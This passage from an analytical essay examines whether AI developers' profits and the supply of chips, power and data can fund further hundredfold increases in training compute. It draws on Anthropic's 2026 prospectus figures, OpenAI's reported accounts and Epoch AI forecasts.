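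How much research spending to charge to one model is partly arbitrary, as the three acknowledged. Including the work on o1 and o3 would make GPT-5 look worse. But some of the $5 billion went into methods that later models also use, and many customers who signed up for GPT-5 presumably stayed for its successor. The estimate is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's gross profit in late 2025 could not support its research budget, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 was a bad investment.

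### What Anthropic earns from serving Claude

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the detailed account of a business that American regulators require before a public share sale. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divided that bill by use, partly with its own estimates:

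| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

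The cost of serving customers little more than doubled while revenue rose 14-fold. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Anthropic was projecting a gross margin of only about 40% as recently as December 2025.

Anthropic's 85% margin isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 33%, because it leaves out free users. Including them lowers Anthropic's margin to about 81%. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which take a cut that Anthropic records as a sales expense. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue.

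Anthropic also runs all its work on one pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between customers and research. If it had wrongly assigned $1 billion of serving costs to research, the true margin would be about six points lower. Even an error of several billion dollars would leave a respectable margin, so it seems safe to conclude that serving Claude makes money.

Whether the margin will last is less certain. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, which tends to keep chips busy and prices high. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. She suggested that pressure from cheaper competitors might have led to them.

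### Whether Claude repays its research

Claude models have short selling lives too. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* pointed out that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic got more than 80% of its revenue from models released within the previous six months. Most software companies can sell a product for years, so their research spending has longer to pay off. To make the comparison fairer, the newsletter moved half of Anthropic's research and development spending into the cost of sales. The share is arbitrary, but this change would lower the first-half gross margin from 85% to about 55%.

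That calculation implies that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half. Its gross profit was $13.9 billion, or $10.8 billion after partner fees and marketing, both more than it spent on research and development.

The test Sevilla and colleagues applied to GPT-5 is even more favourable to Anthropic, because it compares gross profit with the cost of research done before the models went on sale. Anthropic's research spending grew about fivefold in a year, so it almost certainly spent less than $9.7 billion on research in late 2025. Its models of early 2026 therefore seem to have earned back their development costs, which GPT-5 had not done by the time OpenAI replaced it. Altman and Amodei's claim looks right for Anthropic in one very good half-year, but not for OpenAI a few months earlier.

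### Anthropic's profits and losses

Anthropic updated its prospectus on November 2 with third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the new revenue and operating figures, and *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express) reports the quarterly net losses. The first-quarter column below is the half-year totals minus the second quarter, and the third-quarter compute cost is calculated from the reported growth over nine months.

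| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $14.4 billion | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

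Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on compute rented at short notice and a charge for matching employees' donations. The rented compute cost $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill, at prices well above those in the company's long-term contracts. The donation charge was a non-cash expense of $2.0 billion, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

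Anthropic's preferred measure of operating margin, which excludes pay in shares and such donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders, so this measure somewhat overstates the company's profitability.

The change between quarters is more relevant to scaling than the totals. From the first quarter to the second, Anthropic's compute spending rose by $2.2 billion and its revenue by $6.8 billion, or about $3.10 of added revenue for each added dollar of compute. From the second to the third, compute spending rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or about $1.27 per added dollar. Some of the new compute went into research that may pay off later, and much of it was bought at the highest prices. But a company that averages $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute can still earn much less than that on the compute it added most recently.

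The net losses have little to do with running the business. Of the $80.7 billion lost in the first half, $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and an investor lends it $1 billion in return for a note convertible into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the note is worth about $3 billion. Accounting rules treat the note as a debt until the investor converts it, so the company records a loss of about $2 billion without paying anyone.

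Anthropic's charges have therefore grown as it has become more valuable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that they rose from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion the next year and $34.3 billion the year after. Other shareholders bear a cost because the investor gets a valuable stake in the company for a small price, but the charges don't reduce the money the company has for chips. The operating loss was under 1% of the half-year's net loss.

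Cash gives a clearer idea of what Anthropic can afford. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the business generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, after using up $1.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic spent only $482 million on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings (capital expenditure, or capex), which left about $3.4 billion. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. On the favourable reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has spent very little to get where it is, since it has raised $141 billion and still has most of it.

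### OpenAI's reported accounts

OpenAI has put off its own stock market listing until 2027, so its figures still come from press reports and estimates. These suggest it kept less of each dollar of revenue in 2025 than in 2024.

| OpenAI, as reported or estimated | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Inference compute | $2.4 billion, including hosting | $8.8 billion |
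| Gross margin | 40% | 33% |
| Research and development | $5 billion, compute only | $15 billion |

The 2025 figure in the research row is Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of all research costs, including staff, so the row isn't a like-for-like comparison. Serving and research together cost nearly $24 billion in 2025, compared with revenue of $13.1 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an OpenAI income statement with $34 billion of costs. That is about what one would expect for 2025 after adding marketing, administration and some staff costs, and it would mean an operating loss of roughly $21 billion. As at Anthropic, the net loss was far larger, because of about $40 billion of further charges of the kind that come from revaluing investors' notes and shares. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its owners.

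OpenAI also reportedly pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues left this out of GPT-5's costs because they saw it as a way for the two companies to divide the profits. That is reasonable for judging whether AI models can be profitable, but OpenAI can't spend that money on chips. During GPT-5's four months, the payments would have taken about $1.2 billion of the $1.8 billion gross profit.

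OpenAI's 2025 accounts give little support to the idea that profits pay for scaling, because investors' money paid for much of its research. Anthropic in 2026 had far more revenue for each dollar it spent on serving than OpenAI had in 2025, though OpenAI's margins may have improved since then. With only two companies and different years, it's hard to tell how much of the gap reflects better business and how much timing.

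### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has agreed to spend far more than it has spent so far. Published totals for these commitments range from $441 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they include different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $441 billion | The part of seven large contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $630 billion | Those seven contracts in full |
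| $782 to $807 billion | All the deals named in the October filing, including upper limits and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the November 2 filing, including those signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | Committed infrastructure spending in the later prospectus |

Tully (2026) produced the two lowest totals in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Tom's Hardware calculated the middle range, and Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that *The New York Times* reached the same figure as the top of that range. The last total comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

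The risk depends as much on the terms as on the total. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the chips, under commitments that run to 2033 and 2036. It can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. Leaving would save it about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

The payments are spread over a decade or more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. So even if sales stopped growing, a year's revenue would nearly cover the payments due in those 12 months, but would leave nothing for staff, partner fees or other costs.

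The bill will get larger as suppliers deliver more capacity. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals alone would average $103 billion a year. Partner fees and marketing take about 19% of Anthropic's revenue, and its other costs apart from compute and the donation charge run at about $10 billion a year. To break even it would therefore need revenue of roughly

($103 billion + $10 billion) ÷ (1 − 0.19) ≈ $140 billion

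a year, about twice the third-quarter rate. Without the SpaceXAI contract, it would need about $94 billion. Both figures are on the low side, because they leave out the smaller contracts and any new staff.

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. At 47% a quarter, revenue would reach $140 billion a year in about two quarters, while at 10% it would take nearly two years. Growth of 10% a quarter would be excellent for most companies, but it might be too slow for Anthropic if the new capacity arrives early.

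### Who pays for the data centres

Anthropic used $8.95 billion of compute in the first half with less than half a billion dollars of capex, because other companies had bought most of the chips and buildings. A cloud company that builds a data centre and rents it out takes on much of the risk that demand will fall short. According to Tully, Anthropic will now sometimes buy the chips and other equipment for data centres that someone else operates, and such equipment is about 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic expects this to make its compute cheaper, but it will have more of its own money at risk.

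The suppliers also invest in Anthropic. Just before its shares began trading on November 19, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing power. Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Amazon has recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares.

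An Amazon executive deciding whether to build another data centre for Anthropic therefore has to consider Amazon's stake in Anthropic and its marketplace fees as well as the rent. The new chips may help Anthropic grow, which would increase both the value of the stake and the fees. Considering these gains is still a pursuit of profit, so it fits the premise. But if Anthropic's growth disappoints, Amazon could lose on the data centre, the stake and the fees at the same time.

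In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion and its compute bill was $9.8 billion, so customers paid enough to cover the bill without help from suppliers. For current spending, the accounts therefore mostly contradict the argument that this overlap is a sign of overinvestment, with suppliers propping up their own sales. That worry is more reasonable for future spending, because suppliers are building on the strength of Anthropic's promises, and Anthropic needs customers it doesn't yet have to keep them all.

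Spending by the company's customers is evidence of strong demand. By September 2026, more than 11,900 organizations had each spent at least $100,000 with the company over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Excluding individual subscribers, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. It is unusual for so many companies to increase their spending this quickly on something they find useless, although companies can waste money on a fashionable product.

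Most of that revenue could also disappear faster than the commitments. Many customers can reduce or stop their spending whenever they like, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months. OnlyCFO doubted that most customers were yet seeing faster growth or lower costs from their AI spending. If their finance departments agree and cut that spending, Anthropic will still owe Google and Amazon the money it has committed.

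Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. The newsletter took these to be mainly companies distilling Claude to improve their own models. If so, some of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales that help competitors narrow its lead.

Investors mostly agreed with the optimists, at least on the first day. Anthropic had expected to sell shares at $70 to $78 but priced them at $83, and they opened at $111.50. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised but not yet issued, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Analysts disagreed widely. The Tech Portal lists a fair value of $92 from Morningstar and a two-year target of $155 from Melius Research. A high share price makes it easier to raise money for a large training run, whether or not the run turns out to be profitable.

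### How large a step profits could fund

Anthropic had a cash surplus of about $3.4 billion in the first half of the year after all its research spending, a rate of nearly $7 billion a year. A training run ten times as large as Grok 4's would cost about $4.9 billion at the same prices, so Anthropic could pay for one from a year's surplus. A run a hundred times as large would cost far more than that surplus, even at the $20 billion it might cost after three years of falling chip prices.

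That calculation assumes only the final run gets bigger. If other research had to grow in proportion, at OpenAI's 2024 ratio of about nine dollars for every dollar spent on the final run, a $4.9 billion run would need a total research budget of about $49 billion, roughly four times what Anthropic was spending a year on training, research and internal use. The hundredfold run would need a budget of around $200 billion, even at the lower price.

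A company that can afford a run may still lack good reason to buy it, which depends on how its gross profit compares with the cost of the present run. Neither company has published the cost of its latest final runs. The table below assumes that these runs took a tenth of each company's research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024. OpenAI's research compute is a third of its projected $9 billion for 2025.

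| | Gross profit | Research compute | Gross profit ÷ all research compute | Gross profit ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5's four months | $1.8 billion | $3 billion | 0.6 | 6 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $13.9 billion | $5.9 billion | 2.3 | 23 |

If gross profit grows as compute to the power 0.8, it must be at least 1.7 times compute spending to justify a tenfold step and 2.6 times to justify a hundredfold one. If the power is 0.5, the minimums are 4.2 and 11. Counting only the final runs, Anthropic could justify a hundredfold step in either case, and OpenAI could justify a tenfold one. If all research compute has to grow with the run, OpenAI could justify neither step. At the higher power, Anthropic could justify the tenfold step but would fall slightly short of the hundredfold one. Deducting partner fees and marketing lowers its ratio from 2.3 to 1.8, just enough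 for the tenfold step.

Research probably has to grow somewhat as models scale up, but less than proportionally, because developers can test many ideas on small models. If so, judging by Anthropic's 2026 profits, a tenfold step looks like an ordinary investment, while a hundredfold step would need unusually good returns or very little extra research. OpenAI's reported 2025 figures barely support the tenfold step.

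Anthropic doesn't have to rely on profits, though. The listing and the private sale raised its cash to nearly $240 billion, before subtracting anything it has spent since September. A $20 billion run would take less than a tenth of that, and even the $200 billion run is conceivable over several years. Shareholders would then be paying for the hundredfold step in advance, expecting sales that neither company has yet made.

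## Whether the next hundredfold increase can be bought

The fourth premise of the scaling argument is that developers can buy the chips, electricity and data they need. Anthropic has enough cash for a $20 billion training run, but it also needs suppliers with all three to sell.

The largest known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. A run a hundred times as large would take 24.6 billion chip-hours. Nine months has about 6,600 hours, so the developer would need

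24.6 billion ÷ 6,600 ≈ 3.7 million H100s

Newer chips are faster, so analysts count them as H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* bases the conversion on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations relative to an H100's. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If Meta then used all of Hyperion to train one model for nine months, it could finish a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's in about October 2028. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would reach that size in mid-2028, only a few months sooner.

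If the builders finish on time, one more hundredfold increase looks physically possible and nearly on schedule. It is harder to see how that pace could continue afterwards.

### Where the growth in training compute came from

The 5× yearly growth in training compute is roughly the product of three factors:

5 ≈ 1.4 × 1.5 × 2.4

The 1.4 is the yearly growth in the duration of the largest runs, and the 1.5 is the yearly growth in computing power per dollar. The remaining 2.4 comes from developers devoting more dollars' worth of chips to each run, either by getting more chips or by giving the final run a larger share of those they have.

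Chips will probably keep improving for some years, though unevenly. Price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The next generation, Rubin, has started shipping.

Longer runs are close to their limit, because a developer that starts training early has to use old chips and old methods. Suppose it wants to release a model on a fixed date and trains it for *L* years. A longer run does more work, but it also starts earlier, when each dollar bought less effective compute. If the effective compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*, the result is proportional to

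*L* × *e*^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ *g*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.35×, so *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Any longer run would achieve more if it started later. The 90% confidence interval for the best length is 6 to 14 months, mostly because it is uncertain how fast methods improve. If they improved 6× a year, one of the higher estimates, the best length would be under six months.

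Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow 3.6× a year instead of 5×, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.6 years instead of 2.9. Developers could make up the difference by training on more chips at once. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). To reach 5×, the final run would also have to use a larger share of the company's chips each year. OpenAI can keep quadrupling its computing power only if its suppliers grow as fast or it takes chips from other buyers.

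### How long developers can outgrow the chip supply

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales enter the data. Training runs have been growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. For that to continue, the largest run's share of the world's chip time has to double every year.

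The leading developers have room to take a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The shares below use the higher figure.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Share of the world's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
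| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

These are median estimates, and the one for Google DeepMind could be too high by half a million chips or too low by nearly a million. The remaining chips serve smaller developers, cloud customers, image and video generators, and social media recommendation systems.

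There is also room within each company. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and research took about half of all its compute in 2025. Together these suggest that final runs use about 5% of the company's chip time. The number of years that a rising share can cover is

ln(total rise in share) ÷ ln(5 ÷ 2.5)

| | Developer's share of the world's chips | Final run's share of the developer's chip time | Total rise | Years covered |
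|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest rise | 11% to 20% | 5% to 10% | 3.6× | 1.9 |
| Large rise | 11% to 40% | 5% to 25% | 18× | 4.2 |

Counting from the end of 2025, the modest rise runs out in late 2027 and the large one in early 2030. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the chip supply. At 2.5× a year, a hundredfold increase takes five years.

The large rise would also have drawbacks that the table leaves out. A company that uses a quarter of its chip time on one run has less left for the experiments that improve its methods and for the customers whose payments fund its chips. It would also have to outbid other buyers for chips. The price of an hour on an AI chip had already risen about 30% by May 2026, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

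Epoch AI made a similar calculation for those two companies together. If they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five. If the total grows 2.5× a year, their share reaches 80% in three years, by the end of 2028. Even 2.5× isn't guaranteed, because at the current rate of chip improvement it requires total spending on chips to grow about 1.7-fold a year.

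### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 400 times Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimated the limit set by each main input separately, and expected power to be the tightest, followed by chips.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP), estimated in 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
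|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Largest sites at about 1 gigawatt, with the record doubling every 10 months |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | AI capacity well ahead of the forecast, but many projects late |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Sales growing within the forecast range |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Still the most uncertain |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | No known run is large enough to test it |

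Training compute has to grow by an average of 3× a year to get from Grok 4's run in July 2025 to the forecast 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. A developer could reach that level even if its compute grew much more slowly than the trend of 5× a year.

Chip production has grown about as fast as Epoch AI expected. It predicted that the number of AI chips produced would grow 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year. Together, these imply growth in computing power of 1.9× to 2.9× a year, and the actual 2.5× is in the upper half of that range. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* notes that demand still exceeds supply, so a developer with the money to buy chips may have to wait for them.

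Power for AI has grown faster than predicted. The 2024 forecast was that American AI data centres would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI data centres worldwide had already reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. If the American share of that power was 72%, the same as its share of AI compute since 2022, the United States had about 22 gigawatts. That is nearly three-quarters of the 2030 forecast. The two estimates may count capacity differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of the faster growth.

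Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need about 6 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine of 2030 will use 9 gigawatts and 2 million chips, extrapolating from a dataset of more than 500 systems. If the record power capacity for one site keeps doubling every ten months, a 6-gigawatt site would exist by about the end of 2028. Developers could also split a run between sites. Epoch AI has worked out how a 10-gigawatt run could use about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

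Developers can afford to overpay for power, which is one reason for optimism about getting enough of it. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024 and drew 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Building enough gas power capacity to supply it would have cost $1,500 to $4,000, depending on whether the station captured its carbon, so a company would rather pay twice the usual price for electricity than leave the chip idle.

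The American grid is still adding more capacity each year than data centres are taking up, although other users need some of it and old power stations close. Many people are much more pessimistic about the grid. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that power to American data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000 while grid capacity has grown 2%. But the 2% applies to a much larger base. American power stations had a total capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts when Epoch AI made its forecast, so 2% is about 24 gigawatts a year. Data centres took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, or roughly 60 gigawatts, and 19% of that is about 11 gigawatts.

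The more serious problem is timing. Builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. In 2024, a new transmission line typically took about ten years, and a new power station waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. That is why technology companies are building their own gas plants. These avoid the wait for a grid connection, but not the shortages of equipment and skilled workers described in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

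Communication delay matters less. Training processes batches of text one after another, because each batch starts with the parameters the last one produced. Adding chips therefore can't make a run shorter than the number of batches multiplied by the minimum time for each. A balanced run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 410 trillion tokens. At 60 million tokens per batch, which is Epoch AI's guess for GPT-4, that is 6.8 million batches, so a nine-month run has about 3.5 seconds for each. Signals between data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre would take 0.11 seconds of that.

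Reinforcement learning could run into a different delay, because the model has to finish its attempts before the program can score them. If one attempt takes eight hours, only about 820 consecutive rounds fit into nine months. A developer with more chips can run more attempts in each round, but can't run the rounds any faster.

### Whether enough data exists

Under balanced scaling, a run with a hundred times the compute needs about ten times the data. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's compute would use about 41 trillion tokens, and one with a hundred times that compute would use about 410 trillion. In 2024 the largest disclosed training datasets contained about 15 trillion tokens.

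Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates. Its estimates ranged from 100 trillion for collections already compiled to 3,000 trillion with private text included. It expected the web to grow by about half by 2030. Most of this text is of poor quality. Filtering for FineWeb, a well-known public dataset, removed about 85% of the initial tokens. Removing the same share from the indexed web would leave about 75 trillion.

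Developers can stretch good text by training on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out how much repetition helps. Up to four passes were almost as good as new text, and then the benefit faded. Their formula for the equivalent amount of new text is

*D* = *U* × [1 + *R** × (1 − *e*^(−*R* ÷ *R**))]

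where *U* is the amount of unique text, *R* is the number of extra passes and *R** is about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and ten are worth 7.8 times. However often the developer repeats the text, the total can't exceed about 16 times the original.

| Source of text | Equivalent new text |
|---|---|
| Filtered web, one pass | 75 trillion tokens |
| Filtered web, four passes | 280 trillion tokens |
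| Filtered web, ten passes | 580 trillion tokens |
| **Needed for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP** | **410 trillion tokens** |
| Filtered web, unlimited passes | 1,200 trillion tokens |
| **Needed for 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP** | **4,100 trillion tokens** |

About six or seven passes over the available text would supply enough data for the next hundredfold increase in compute. If half the compute went to reinforcement learning, pretraining would need only about 290 trillion tokens, or a little over four passes. The hundredfold increase after that would need more than three times as much text as any amount of repetition could supply.

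That makes a tenfold increase in useful data look possible once but not twice, and even the first increase depends on the quality of the web. If only 30 trillion tokens are good enough, reaching 410 trillion would take nearly 30 passes, far beyond the point where repetition still helps much. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that text may already be short for models trained with 2026 compute. Companies that train small models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, also need more data than these figures allow for.

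Epoch AI estimates that images and video might add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens before filtering. But nobody knows how much a model learns about law or programming from videos, so counting these tokens as a replacement for text is risky.

The other option is to have models write the data. Epoch AI roughly estimated the compute this would take. The estimate assumes that an existing model writes the training text for a new one with ten times the training compute. To make its text good enough, the old model reasons at length, which takes about ten times the usual compute, or 20 FLOP per parameter for each token it produces. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and needs 6 FLOP per parameter to train on each token, which is about 19 FLOP for each of the old model's parameters. Writing the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, so replacing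 all the human text would double the compute for a run. That is expensive, but a developer already willing to pay for a hundredfold increase could afford it.

In 2024, Epoch AI called training on model-generated data speculative because nobody had shown that it worked for pretraining frontier models. A model trained too heavily on other models' output can also stop improving or get worse. The evidence since then is still strongest for mathematics and programming. A leading developer also has no better model to distill.

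Reinforcement learning needs tasks rather than text, and an environment where a program can run and score each attempt. Tasks and environments may be harder to buy than chips. The reinforcement learning experiments suggest that a developer needs new and harder problems as its model improves, probably for each kind of work it wants to sell. Post-training used so little compute until 2024 that these experiments can't show whether developers could build enough good tasks for a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's.

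The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* combines these concerns. It predicts that natural text will run out at about the time compute growth slows, between 2027 and 2029, and cites signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If so, more reinforcement learning wouldn't make up for the shortage of text, though experiments on this point have had mixed results.

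### Permits, votes and pauses

Data centre builders already miss many deadlines. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of projects due in 2026 would be late. Of the 110 planned for 2025, 26% were late, and builders quietly changed the dates of another 10%. If Hyperion or a similar site opened a year late, the next hundredfold increase would take about 3.9 years instead of 2.9, and the growth of training compute would slow from 5× to 3.3× a year.

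Regulators can cause delays that paying more won't shorten. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast cited Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania as evidence that large sites were feasible. The federal grid regulator then rejected the plant owner's request to send Amazon more power directly, and the companies had to restructure the deal, according to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026). In Texas, large customers waiting for a grid connection wanted 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 474 gigawatts by June 2026, about 90% of it for data centres. The state responded by freezing new permits. McEntush wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in AI, but he agrees that many of the requests are speculative and that developers often submit one project at several sites, which makes the queue a poor measure of real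 demand. Even so, a freeze delays the serious projects too.

Voters have become another obstacle. Arshad reports that on November 3, 2026, they rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those places aren't typical, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people already object. But in a national survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, including 70% of those under 30.

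Money could settle part of this dispute. Researchers at Cornell University found that data centres on four grids paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. Companies could easily pay the other $5.1 billion, which is about half a percent of the nearly $1 trillion a year they are spending on AI chips and data centres. Noise and water use are harder to compensate for, and a town can refuse any offer. A developer that needs only one enormous site can look elsewhere, but each refusal delays it.

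In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also chose to pause some of their training after safety incidents involving their own AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that scaling will continue through the decade, but lists tight regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons it might not. A two-month pause during a hundredfold scale-up would slow growth only from 5× to about 4.6× a year. A pause that lasts until researchers solve a safety problem is harder to plan for, because nobody knows how long the research will take and buying more chips may not speed it up.
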